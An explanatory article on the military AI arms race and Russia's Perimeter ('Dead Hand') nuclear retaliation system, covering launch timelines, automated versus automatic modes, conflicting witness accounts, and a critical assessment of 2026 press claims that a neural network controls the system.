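# The military AI arms race and the claimed AI-enabled nuclear and naval systems of Russia and other states

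## What does nuclear stability depend on, and what can be automated?

The military AI arms race is the competition among states, chiefly the United States, China and Russia, to build artificial intelligence into their armed forces. Most of it concerns conventional war, including drones, supply and the analysis of surveillance footage. A smaller and far more secretive part concerns nuclear weapons. According to press reports, and sometimes officials, Russia in particular has an AI-directed nuclear retaliation system and AI-directed submarines. Other nuclear-armed states are considering new software for the systems that detect an attack and relay orders to the forces. Judging these claims requires knowing what the systems protect and what the people in them do now.

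*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes nuclear deterrence as preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable harm. This threat depends on a state's ability to retaliate with the forces that survive an attack, which is called a second strike. An enemy could try to prevent a second strike by destroying the weapons, or by launching a decapitation strike to destroy the state's leaders and command posts before they can order retaliation. A decapitation strike might leave hundreds of missiles intact but nobody able to fire them.

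Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear state gains by striking first in a crisis (crisis stability) or feels forced into a rapid build-up (arms-race stability). Definitions vary. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) adopts one based on countries' confidence that their adversaries could not undermine their deterrent. Confidence matters because a government that wrongly believes its missiles are vulnerable will act as though they were. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) gives the example of satellites and image-recognition software that could spot truck-mounted missiles preparing to fire. Even if the satellites did not work very well, a country with a small arsenal might respond by planning to shoot earlier, which damages crisis stability, by building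 more missiles, which damages arms-race stability, or by doing both.

"Shooting earlier" usually means launch on warning: firing after sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads land. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with what is left. (A third term, "launch under attack", causes confusion. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, uses it for a prompt launch before most of the warheads explode, while Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses it for waiting until the first ones have.)

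Launch on warning has a long history in both the United States and Russia. The National Security Archive's *Launch Warning Nuclear Strategy Its Insider Critics* (2019) includes a 1968 history of the US Strategic Air Command, which then ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles. The history called firing on warning "the best military answer" to Soviet submarine missiles that might hit American silos before the missiles inside could launch. The option entered official US war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan. It was Moscow's main option, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's book on Russian nuclear forces. Washington is now deliberately vague about whether it would launch on warning.

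Critics want the United States to give up the option of prompt launch because the country received several false warnings during the Cold War, and a president who had acted on one within half an hour would have started a nuclear war. Defenders reply that having the option does not oblige anyone to use it, and that no president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out Russian attack. The disagreement is largely about how people behave when they have only a few minutes to decide.

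### From detection to launch

Nuclear command and control is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to decide whether to use nuclear weapons and to transmit the order. In the United States it consists of about 250 separate systems, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). These systems have to meet what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement, that the weapons must always fire when the president orders it and never otherwise. The two goals conflict because almost anything that makes an unauthorised launch harder also makes an authorised one slower.

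A nuclear response to an attack has five steps: detection, assessment, decision, transmission and launch. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) reconstructs how many minutes they would take in one scenario, a Russian missile attack on the United States. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer and a well-known critic of launch on warning.

Infrared satellites detect a missile's hot exhaust about one minute after launch. Early-warning teams begin their assessment at once, and by minute 4 they must report no, medium or high confidence that North America is under attack. If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and whichever advisers they can reach. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options at around minute 9.

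The president then has until about minute 17 to decide. Ground radars first detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. American practice requires two independent kinds of sensor to agree before anyone trusts a warning, so in this scenario data from the second sensor may arrive when the president is already halfway through deliberating.

Transmission takes around three minutes. The president proves their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends out an order half the length of a tweet. Crews check the order against codes they hold, unlock the missiles and send the launch signal by minute 22. The missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. The first Russian warheads explode between minutes 27 and 30.

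That leaves roughly seven minutes for the decision. The Congressional Research Service cites outside analysts' similar estimate of under ten minutes, while Hruby and Miller put decision time at about fifteen. All of these assume missiles fired from Russian territory, which take around 30 minutes to arrive. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast might take half that time. In Blair's timeline, the briefing ends at minute 10, and sending and authenticating the order takes another five minutes, so these steps alone would fill a 15-minute flight and leave no time to decide. Staff would presumably shorten or skip some steps, but this time pressure is why fear of decapitation centres on missiles launched from close by.

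The Russian chain has the same five steps but different safeguards. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, a satellite alert goes to duty officers, who judge whether it is credible, and activates a network linking the supreme commander (the president), the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The supreme commander can then issue a preliminary command, which allows a launch order to be transmitted later but does not launch anything. The launch order itself can be given only after a "missile attack" signal, which normally requires radar to confirm the satellite detection. In a Russian first strike there would be no attack to detect, so the supreme commander and the defence minister would have to order staff to generate the signal manually. This prevents the supreme commander from starting a war alone. Almost no information about the system is public, according to the chapter.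 It also relies heavily on an earlier book by Blair, so the accounts of the two countries are less independent than they look.

### Why submarines change the calculation

The time pressure comes mostly from weapons at fixed locations, such as missiles in silos. If one warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo, the silo has a chance of 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64, of surviving six warheads. (The chapter on Russian forces gives this as a kill probability above 98 per cent.) An attacker with enough warheads can calculate these odds years in advance, and the defender, knowing this, has a reason to fire the silo missiles before they are lost.

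A ballistic-missile submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles and relies on staying hidden. Hays rates submarines as the most survivable part of the American force because an attacker does not know where to aim when they are at sea. They are also slow to fire. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* gives a launch process of twelve minutes for submarine missiles and two for land-based ones. In Blair's scenario, the American submarines begin launching at minute 35 or later, after Russian warheads have landed. The delay hardly matters, because a government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether the attack is real.

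Submarines are easy targets in port and hard to communicate with at sea. They stay submerged to avoid detection and depend on very low frequency radio, which penetrates seawater and which the US Navy can send from aircraft trailing long wire antennas. A hidden submarine also still needs somebody to send the launch order, so even a state whose missiles are safe has to worry about a decapitation strike on its leaders. Perimeter, the Soviet and Russian backup system that sends launch orders by command missile, is meant to address this risk.

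### Three kinds of software, two modes

Boulanin uses "artificial intelligence" as a broad term for techniques that let computers solve problems that previously required human thought, and notes that people stop calling a technique AI once it becomes ordinary. This partly explains why Mishra and Reiner, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, can say AI has been integral to nuclear systems "for decades" while other writers, who have different software in mind, treat it as new.

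Fixed-rule automation follows if-then instructions that programmers wrote in advance. A thermostat is a simple example, and an aircraft autopilot is a more demanding one. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can trace a mistake to the rule that caused it. Its weakness is that it can fail in situations for which nobody wrote a rule.

Machine learning software extracts statistical patterns from a large number of examples instead of following written rules. Engineers use it for tasks such as telling pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, where nobody can state the rules precisely. Film recommendations work the same way. Even the engineers may be unable to explain a given result, and performance can collapse on inputs unlike the examples. The method is hard to apply to nuclear command because there are so few nuclear crises to learn from. Messmer (2025), in *What happens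 if AI goes nuclear?*, warns that a system trained on other kinds of crisis could misread a nuclear one. Developers can add simulated data, but the software then learns whatever the simulation's designers assumed.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. They can summarise a stack of reports in seconds, but they can also produce fluent but false statements. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five officially recognised nuclear powers, identifies these models as an exceptional risk to stability because they are opaque and unreliable.

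What a system may do without human approval is a separate question from how it works. In automated mode, machines collect and process information, but a person takes the final step, as when a smoke detector alerts a guard who decides whether to call the fire brigade. In automatic mode, once someone has switched the system on, it acts when set conditions are met, without further human decision, as a fire sprinkler does.

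Proving that a nuclear system uses machine learning would not prove that it can fire on its own, or the reverse. Much of the reporting on Russian systems confuses the two. A common type of fire sprinkler has a glass bulb that bursts at a certain temperature, so it acts by itself without a computer. A chatbot that drafts a letter has billions of learned parameters but cannot send anything unless someone connects it to a mail program.

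Automation can also restrain a launch. Russia's requirement for a "missile attack" signal, for example, is a fixed rule that holds back a launch order.

### Where on the chain?

Governments usually answer worries about nuclear automation by promising to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a stated action cannot happen unless a person decides on it. If the human is "on the loop", the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene; a human "out of the loop" does neither. The value of the promise depends greatly on which action it covers. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found little clarity about what states mean by these terms.

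Hruby and Miller describe a Russian early warning system that automatically alerts leaders when it registers a launch. A duty officer, on a separate channel, can argue for blocking the alert as an error. A person still decides whether to launch, but nobody has to approve the alert before it goes to leaders. The US general then in charge of defending North America told Congress in 2020 that humans should be on the loop rather than in it for missile detection, because machines are faster.

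The table lists uses of automation, from the workshop to the launch order. The sources often refer to "AI" without naming the technique, so the middle column is no more precise.

| Place on the chain | Task and kind of automation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, before any crisis | Predicting when missile parts will wear out (machine learning) | Russian researchers published a model in 2018, having tried it on air conditioners (Stefanovich) |
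| Detection | Picking a missile's heat signature out of the background (automated signal recognition) | On US satellites since the 1970s (Hays) |
| Assessment | Merging military, commercial and government sensor data ("AI") | Reported US project called Pathfinder (Hruby and Miller) |
| Decision | Modelling an enemy's reactions, suggesting options ("AI") | Proposed (Hays) |
| Transmission | Rerouting messages around damaged or jammed links ("AI") | Proposed (Hays; Hruby and Miller) |
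| Launch | Firing once set conditions are met (automatic mode; fixed rules would do) | Technically feasible (Stefanovich); Hruby and Miller advise against it |

A spokesman could truthfully say "we use AI in our nuclear forces" even if the country used AI only for the tasks in the top row. The Russian examples come from Dmitry Stefanovich, an analyst at a Moscow research institute. He also lists logistics, early warning and missile guidance among the uses Russia has adopted or plans.

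In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* predicts that the new software will arrive first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, the middle of the chain. If software there can tell a missile from a reflection of sunlight sooner and more reliably, the president might have nine or ten minutes instead of seven, which Messmer thinks could lower the risk of war. But the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI spread across the whole system may give leaders false confidence in what it shows them. The same tool could easily have both effects. Extra minutes help only if the leader uses them to question the machine's output, and automation bias, the tendency to accept that output without checking it enough, makes this less likely.

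Stefanovich worries less about machines that fire missiles than about officers who keep every formal power of decision but form their whole view of a crisis from a machine's conclusions. Stefanovich holds that a human is always part of Russia's decision chain for a launch, but adds that handing the retaliation order to machines "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates quickly.

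## How does Russia's Perimeter system pass on a launch order?

By the mid-1980s, Soviet engineers had designed a system that, once someone had switched it on, would retaliate for a nuclear attack without any human decision. Perimeter, the system that entered service, seems to automate nearly everything except the decision to retaliate. If an attack kills the country's leaders or cuts them off, officers in a protected bunker can order retaliation. Rockets carrying radio transmitters then broadcast the order to any surviving missiles. Witnesses disagree about how much the officers decide, and most of the public evidence comes from a handful of people.

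Work on Perimeter began in the 1970s out of fear of a decapitation strike, according to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026). The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that the fear took hold in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station American Pershing II missiles in Europe. The Pershings reached West Germany in December 1983. Soviet planners assumed that a strike would land 10 to 15 minutes after radar detected it, according to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), in *Wired*.

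Missiles fired from the United States would have given more notice. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles, said that satellites would detect the launch about 30 minutes before impact and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before. He was interviewed for a Pentagon-funded study, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party defence official who joined the interview, said that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, and concluded that the Pershings' only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

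### From warning to launch

Perimeter backs up Kazbek, the regular network that links the president with the two top defence officials. According to Ryabikhin's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), each of the three has a portable terminal, the "nuclear briefcase", and the missile forces need codes from at least two of them. Korobushin said that in Soviet times an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, but that speed doesn't help if the people with the briefcases are dead.

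The backup sequence starts like the regular one, with a warning of an attack and then the preliminary command. The leader would probably also give the command posts permission to retaliate on their own if they lose contact, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993) describes a "fail deadly" message that has much the same purpose. It contains part of the unlock codes that the General Staff normally keeps from lower ranks.

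The reserve command posts then wait. Russia has several, including some in aircraft. The best known, inside a mountain in the Urals called Kosvinsky Kamen, was designed to survive a direct nuclear hit. In *Is the Dead Hand back?*, Podvig (2026) translates a chronology of the military unit that runs this post. A 1981 survey confirmed that the mountain's rock was unusually transparent to radio waves, which is useful for a post with buried antennas, and construction began the next year.

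During the wait, equipment monitors whether the link to the leadership still works and whether nuclear weapons have exploded on national territory. The sensors reportedly detect ground shocks, light, radiation and air pressure, though accounts differ slightly. If the link has failed and the sensors have registered explosions, the officers on duty can order a launch using their own codes.

Their order goes to the command missiles, which may be as far as 600 miles away, according to Blair. A command missile carries a transmitter instead of a warhead. The first type was a converted silo missile, and later ones use mobile launchers. Korobushin said the special silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with somewhere over 100 for ordinary Soviet missiles. The extra protection makes sense because losing a few command missiles could leave hundreds of other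 missiles without a launch order.

The command missiles repeat the launch order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields. Silo missiles that survived the attack receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews. Later versions also transmit to mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

The Soviet Union tested Perimeter's relay of a launch order on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two long-range missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable. According to Blair, who interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, the General Staff had activated a radio station near Moscow from a simulated war room in Leningrad. The station sent the launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, that missile relayed the order to a second missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to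 a target area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that the relay worked, but much weaker evidence of how the order would originate in a real war.

### The launch rule in three cases

The bunker may order a launch if three conditions are all met: the leader has issued the preliminary command and the permission that goes with it, sensors have detected nuclear explosions on national territory, and the bunker has no contact with the leadership.

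| Case | Preliminary command (P) | Detonations (D) | Contact with leaders (C) | May the bunker order a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False warning | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Detonation, leaders still in contact | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the leaders decide |
| True decapitation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

In the first case, a flock of geese on the radar looks like an attack and the leader issues the preliminary command. No explosion follows, so the bunker gains no authority to launch, even if a power cut breaks its link to Moscow. However, the rule does not stop the leader from ordering a launch on warning through Kazbek.

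In the second case, a nuclear weapon has exploded but the leaders can still give orders, so they decide whether to launch. Thompson adds that the system shuts down if between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack. In the third, the explosions have also cut the link to the leaders, and the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty. That might be a senior minister sent in during the crisis or, as Thompson points out, a 25-year-old junior officer.

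Requiring all the conditions protects against many single faults. An earthquake can shake a seismic sensor, for example, but it does not produce a nuclear flash or radiation. The protection is weakened because the conditions are not independent. One nuclear weapon exploding over Moscow could meet the detonation condition and cut the link at the same moment. No public version of the rule includes a test of who fired the weapon or whether they meant to.

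The rule can also prevent retaliation against a real attack, because the bunker has no authority to launch if a decapitation strike succeeds before anyone issues the preliminary command (P). A leader could avoid this by issuing the command early in a crisis, without waiting for a warning. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that this is possible when the forces are already on high alert. But the system might then spend days, rather than minutes, with its first condition met.

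### Who decides in the bunker?

The public first learned of the system from Blair's article in the *New York Times* in October 1993. It described a "doomsday machine" that could fire thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead. A small team had to be present, but only for "certain mechanical procedures". Other specialists the newspaper consulted thought this unlikely but by no means impossible, *The Independent* reported.

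Khodorkovsky identifies Blair's source as Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command and control. Yarynich later corrected the impression that a machine made the choice, saying that the final decision belonged to the people in the bunker. He repeated the point to Thompson in 2009, saying that if there are explosions and all communications are broken, the people there "can—I would like to underline can—launch".

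Both men say there are people in the bunker, but they disagree about whether those people make a decision or just operate the equipment. Some of the confusion comes from how the missiles themselves are launched. In 2006, Podvig objected on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that Blair had mixed up the launch with the order. Missiles may well leave their silos without help from local crews, but this has little to do with whether a human gave the order.

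Former Soviet officials contradicted one another too. Korobushin said in December 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the command missiles, so nobody needed "to push a button". When asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he replied that the system was switched off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed this sensor trigger and that his superiors had approved it. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized".

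So according to the automatic trigger's designer, the general who said it existed had helped to stop it. The records of both interviews are based on notes rather than recordings, so a misunderstanding is possible. Other witnesses gave conflicting accounts. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that General Andrian Danilevich called automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable" and said that the Soviets had stopped developing them. Several other interviewees said that the trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis.

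*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes another automatic design. The leader would have activated Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would have launched unless a stop order arrived within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation for a decapitation strike while letting the leader cancel after a false alarm. The planners rejected the scheme because the stop order might not have gotten through, perhaps because of a broken cable, and a false alarm would then have ended in a nuclear war.

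The best evidence against a working automatic system is a 1985 internal memorandum on making the strategic forces more effective, written by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department responsible for the defence industry. Belyakov complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis. The passage, which Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces published in 2006, includes the words "with a notification to the adversary".

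Khodorkovsky says Perimeter entered combat service in January 1985, though Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry's website, gives 1986. Someone in Belyakov's position would be unlikely to complain that a fully automatic system was being neglected if the country had just put one into service. The memorandum was also written for colleagues rather than foreign interviewers, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory years later. It doesn't rule out a change after 1985.

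It is also not fully clear what the equipment could do. In 2006 Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that it could already work in automatic mode in the 1980s. The most likely way to reconcile these statements is that the Soviet military could have run the system automatically but chose not to. Viktor Khalin, a retired general who worked on modernising the system, has since written that it can operate in either mode.

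Yarynich was a source for many of these accounts, including Blair's, Thompson's and the chapter on Russian forces. Russian officials have added very little, though Ryabikhin reports that the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces confirmed in a 2011 newspaper interview that Perimeter exists and is on duty.

### One channel among several

Podvig uses "Dead Hand" for a general approach to nuclear command that the Soviet Union developed and Russia, by all indications, still follows. Under this approach, reserve command posts can order retaliation if the leadership is gone, and they have many ways of sending the order. Perimeter is one of those ways, though many writers treat "Dead Hand" and "Perimeter" as two names for the same machine. The bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen is likewise one of several command posts.

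Delegated launch authority and Perimeter's command missiles can each be used without the other. After a decapitation strike, a reserve post with a working radio link could order retaliation without using Perimeter at all. A living president could also use the command missiles because the ordinary lines had failed, without having delegated any authority. An enemy who jammed the command missiles would block one channel, but the officers in the reserve posts would still have permission to retaliate and perhaps other means of doing so.

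Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) used procurement records to document a large upgrade of the Kosvinsky bunker between 2018 and 2024. Building work at one command post is weak evidence that Russia now commands its nuclear forces in a new way. Podvig told The Insider that "nothing was ever deactivated" (*Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system*, 2026).

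### Does Perimeter let leaders wait?

Some of the people who worked on Perimeter or knew of it believed that the "doomsday machine" made nuclear war less likely. Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" on the Soviet side. Yarynich likewise said it was meant "to avoid a tragic mistake." Leaders who were sure of retaliation would not need to fire on a doubtful warning. They could issue the preliminary command and wait to see whether anything exploded, since an explosion is far easier to confirm than a launch thousands of miles away.

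Suppose that a warning has probability *p* of being real. If it is real, waiting leads to a loss *L*, the retaliation that the country can no longer carry out. If it is false, launching leads to a loss *W*, a nuclear war started by mistake. A leader who weighs only these two losses will launch when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, which means when *p* is above *W*/(*L* + *W*). To take invented numbers, if *W* is ten times *L*, the leader launches when *p* is above about 91 per cent. If Perimeter cuts *L* to a tenth of what it was, the threshold rises to about 99 per cent. The system is supposed to reduce the loss from waiting, but it does not make the warning any more accurate.

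This reassurance would work even if the enemy did not know about Perimeter, which may help explain why the Soviet Union kept it secret even from its own arms negotiators. But Soviet leaders also had to believe they could ride out an attack, and the evidence that they did is mixed. Podvig says retaliation after riding out an attack had been the forces' main mode of operation since the early 1970s, but the chapter in his earlier book names launch on warning instead. Korobushin, who was responsible for the control systems, said the main objective was to launch as soon as the enemy's missiles were detected, and pointed to silo missiles that could be ready in 60 seconds. Surikov went further and told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because the people who knew the systems best did not trust them to survive an attack and respond.

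Part of the problem is that Perimeter protects the launch order but not the missiles. For a country with much of its force in silos, *L* stays fairly high however well the command missiles work. Perimeter helps most when the danger is a small strike on Moscow and least when it is an all-out attack on the missile fields.

The preliminary command could also be issued by mistake. Because it launches nothing, a leader may be willing to issue it on weaker evidence than a launch order would require. The stabilising argument recommends this, but it means that the rule's first condition will sometimes be met without good reason. At least once, the Rocket Forces' command center sent out a preliminary command in error, without a leader's decision, and most of the units that received it recognised the mistake. After such an error, a launch from the bunker would still require explosions and a broken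 link. The danger is therefore greatest during a real crisis, when a single nuclear explosion could meet both conditions.

The last safeguard would then be the officer in the bunker. Thompson asked Yarynich whether any soldier in that position, with a checklist to follow and every sign that the country had been destroyed, would refuse to launch. "I cannot say if I would push the button," Yarynich replied. Podvig doubts it matters much whether an officer turns a key on seeing a red light or the light's signal goes straight to the circuit. He worries more about automation earlier in the process, when people and machines judge the warning data and the leader decides whether to issue the preliminary command.

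## Is Perimeter controlled by artificial intelligence?

There is no good public evidence that artificial intelligence controls Perimeter. The claim comes from commentators and from unsourced sentences in the Russian press, and a version of it was circulating years before journalists had documents about the recent upgrade. There is much stronger evidence that Russia has rebuilt one of its main nuclear command bunkers, and fairly good evidence that the equipment there can run in automatic mode. Press coverage in September and October 2026 conflated these claims, so within days reports about construction work had become reports about a neural network.

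### Who says that AI is in charge?

The fullest version of the claim appeared on 1 October 2026 in *Автоматика Судного дня* ("Doomsday Automation"), an article on Life.ru, a Russian news site that receives money from the country's digital ministry. The headline advertises an explanation of how the Dead Hand's neural network will send NATO back to the Stone Age, but the article has only one sentence about the network. In it, the writer claims, citing only "available information", that the modern system has a neural network and works even faster than before.

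"Faster" refers to a computer that Pyotr Kazulsky had described to the same site some years earlier. He said that several institutes had built it and that by the late 1990s it gave the order to retaliate within 45 seconds of finishing its checks. Life.ru calls Kazulsky a former employee of the Research Institute of Applied Informatics but doesn't mention any role in the project. His account also conflicts with Yarynich's, in which people made the decision.

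Speed is poor evidence of AI. A computer from the 1990s could compare a few sensor readings with fixed limits in well under a second. If the 45 seconds are real, they are more likely a pause for somebody to respond or the time it takes to send messages.

Anatoly Matviychuk, a retired colonel, is the only named person in the article who talks about artificial intelligence. He says the AI "understands" that people are in control and periodically prompts them for a response. If none comes, he says, it "understands" that they have lost control and that a nuclear attack has happened, and it then strikes automatically. Life.ru gives his rank but no post connected with nuclear command.

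What Matviychuk describes wouldn't need AI. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must press at regular intervals. If the driver has a heart attack and stops responding, the brakes come on, and this requires no understanding of what happened.

The rest of what Life.ru describes is also a fixed rule. Sensors measure radiation at places such as the Kremlin, the General Staff and the missile bases. If the level is too high, the system alerts a duty officer and requests confirmation from the leadership, and if nobody answers, it launches. Alexei Leonkov, a military commentator, likewise describes an automatic launch without mentioning AI. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, was probably the person in the article best placed to know, but Life.ru quotes him only on a different problem, that Russia could retaliate only with the missiles that survived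 the first strike.

A similar claim in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's newspaper, looks more official. The day after the investigation came out, Yesina (2026) wrote in *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* that an autonomous control system decides whether to launch the command missiles. She called it a complex software package based on artificial intelligence that processes data from radars and from seismic, radiation and pressure sensors. She gave no source for this.

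There are other reasons to distrust the passage. It describes a timer mode as a working option, but Soviet planners rejected a very similar mode, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*. The article also misnames Valery Yarynich as "Vladimir Yarynin". Its sentence about the autonomous system closely matches one in *Ultimate deterrent*, an apparently older English article that a user named Papichulo pasted into a Hungarian web forum. The newspaper was most likely reusing stock text about Perimeter and had learned nothing new about its software.

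The story of an AI Dead Hand predates the 2026 investigation. Griffin (2017) repeated it nine years earlier in *Russia reportedly re-activates autonomous “Deadhand” AI, plugs it into nuclear arsenal*, published on the website Fanatical Futurist.

Machine learning also seems to add little to the launch decision. The three yes-or-no conditions in the public accounts make eight possible combinations, and a programmer could easily write out the correct response to each. Machine learning might help with one of the inputs, such as telling a distant nuclear explosion from an earthquake, but the launch rule would stay the same.

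### Two million documents and a mountain

The investigation that set off the 2026 coverage came out on 26 September. Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, conducted it jointly with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group founded by Mikhail Khodorkovsky. During 2024 Danwatch collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. The authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but Danwatch got around this using scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The Insider puts the total at about 2.5 million documents and public records, with procurement files going back to 2011. The investigators compared the documents with satellite images, soldiers' photographs and accounts from people who had served at the site.

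The site is Object 1335, code-named Grot ("grotto"), the command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen. In 2018 the defence ministry began placing thousands of orders for it. Purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021 and continued until at least 2024. NV's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* gives the longest list of what the ministry bought:

| Item | Minimum quantity, 2018 to August 2024 |
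|---|---|
| Steel | 22,000 tonnes |
| Cement | 56,500 tonnes |
| Sand and crushed stone | 13,000 tonnes |
| Steel pipe | 170 km |
| Electrical cable | about 600 km |
| Lamps | 14,000 |
| Transformers and substations | 30 and 21 |
| Ventilation units | 182 |

Per Goltermann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark, estimated that the cement would make around 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. That is about 377 kilograms of cement per cubic metre, a normal mix. But that much concrete would also require more than 250,000 tonnes of sand and stone, roughly twenty times the amount in the records. Perhaps the builders crushed rock dug out of the mountain, or perhaps many orders are missing from the records. Danwatch treats its totals as minimums.

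The Dossier Center counted at least 24 underground spaces in the bunker, and the main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres from the emergency exits in a straight line. One former soldier said people travelled through the tunnels by bus. Satellite images show heaps of excavated rock and what look like six new entrances.

Kaduk (2026), in *"Мертвая рука" Путина* ("Putin's 'Dead Hand'"), a Ukrainian summary of the Sunday Times story, repeats a suggestion that Russia left the documents open on purpose so that Western intelligence services would read them. This is possible but not very likely, because there were repeated attempts to close the database, and inventing thousands of orders for lamps and heaters would be a laborious way to send a message. The spoil heaps are visible from space, so at least the digging is real.

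### What can cement and cable show about software?

Purchase records are good evidence of when the work happened, how large it was and what dangers the builders had in mind. The orders include earthquake-resistant equipment and filters against radioactive dust and chemical and biological agents, so the builders evidently expected people to keep working there during an attack. According to one procurement document, the bunker will hold control and communications systems and permanent facilities for staff on combat duty. The bunker is therefore unlikely to be wholly unmanned, but the document doesn't show what the staff are allowed to decide.

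The records are much less useful for finding out what the computers do. An invoice for a cable doesn't show whether it carries an officer's orders or a program's output. Blueprints may show where equipment is, but not who or what controls it.

The bunker's cooling capacity does not show whether AI directs Perimeter. In 2019 Russia bought refrigeration equipment with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts for the bunker. That would be enough to cool a few thousand of the chips that companies use to train large AI models, but it would also suit a bunker full of radio transmitters, communications gear and ordinary computers, whose heat has to be removed when they run underground. A small neural network that sorts sensor readings could run on a laptop, so even a much smaller cooling capacity would not have ruled out AI.

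The fact that nobody has found an order for AI software is also only weak evidence that Perimeter doesn't use it. Contractors at Object 1335 needed licences from the FSB, the Russian security service, for work involving state secrets. The journalists could identify Danish insulation and Swiss valves from the database, but a defence ministry would be very unlikely to publish a contract for launch-control software.

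The Sunday Times conceded that it could not confirm the exact purpose of individual parts of the site, according to BFM.ru's *The Times: Россия вновь активировала ядерный объект «Мертвая рука»* (2026). The same report quotes Arbatov, an academician of the Russian Academy of Sciences, who considers the foreign coverage mostly assumption. His criticism is fair when applied to claims about the system's inner workings, but not to claims about the construction.

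### The general who described two modes

The investigators relied on published accounts by retired officers to explain how Perimeter works. The most important of these officers is Major-General Viktor Khalin, who is much better placed to know than Matviychuk or Kazulsky. *Для Путина на Урале построили «бункер Судного дня» на случай ядерной войны*, a Moscow Times report reposted by BlackSeaNews, says he helped to create Perimeter in the 1970s and led its modernisation from 2005 to 2010. Khalin said that Vladimir Putin signed a secret decree in May 2005 ordering a new control component. By 2010 engineers had tested it and sent it to the mountain.

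Khalin published his recollections in the newspaper *Veteran Missileman*. In 2022 he wrote that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation on experimental combat duty at Object 1335. Colonel Y. Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. In 2026 Khalin wrote that it had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike", as The Insider translates it. According to Khodorkovsky, another of Khalin's articles says that Russia's leaders now have virtually reliable means of retaliating in both "automated" and "automatic" modes.

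Perimeter would operate without the officer in the bunker only in automatic mode, which the leadership would first have to switch on. Khalin described what the equipment can do, which doesn't show that it is routinely used that way.

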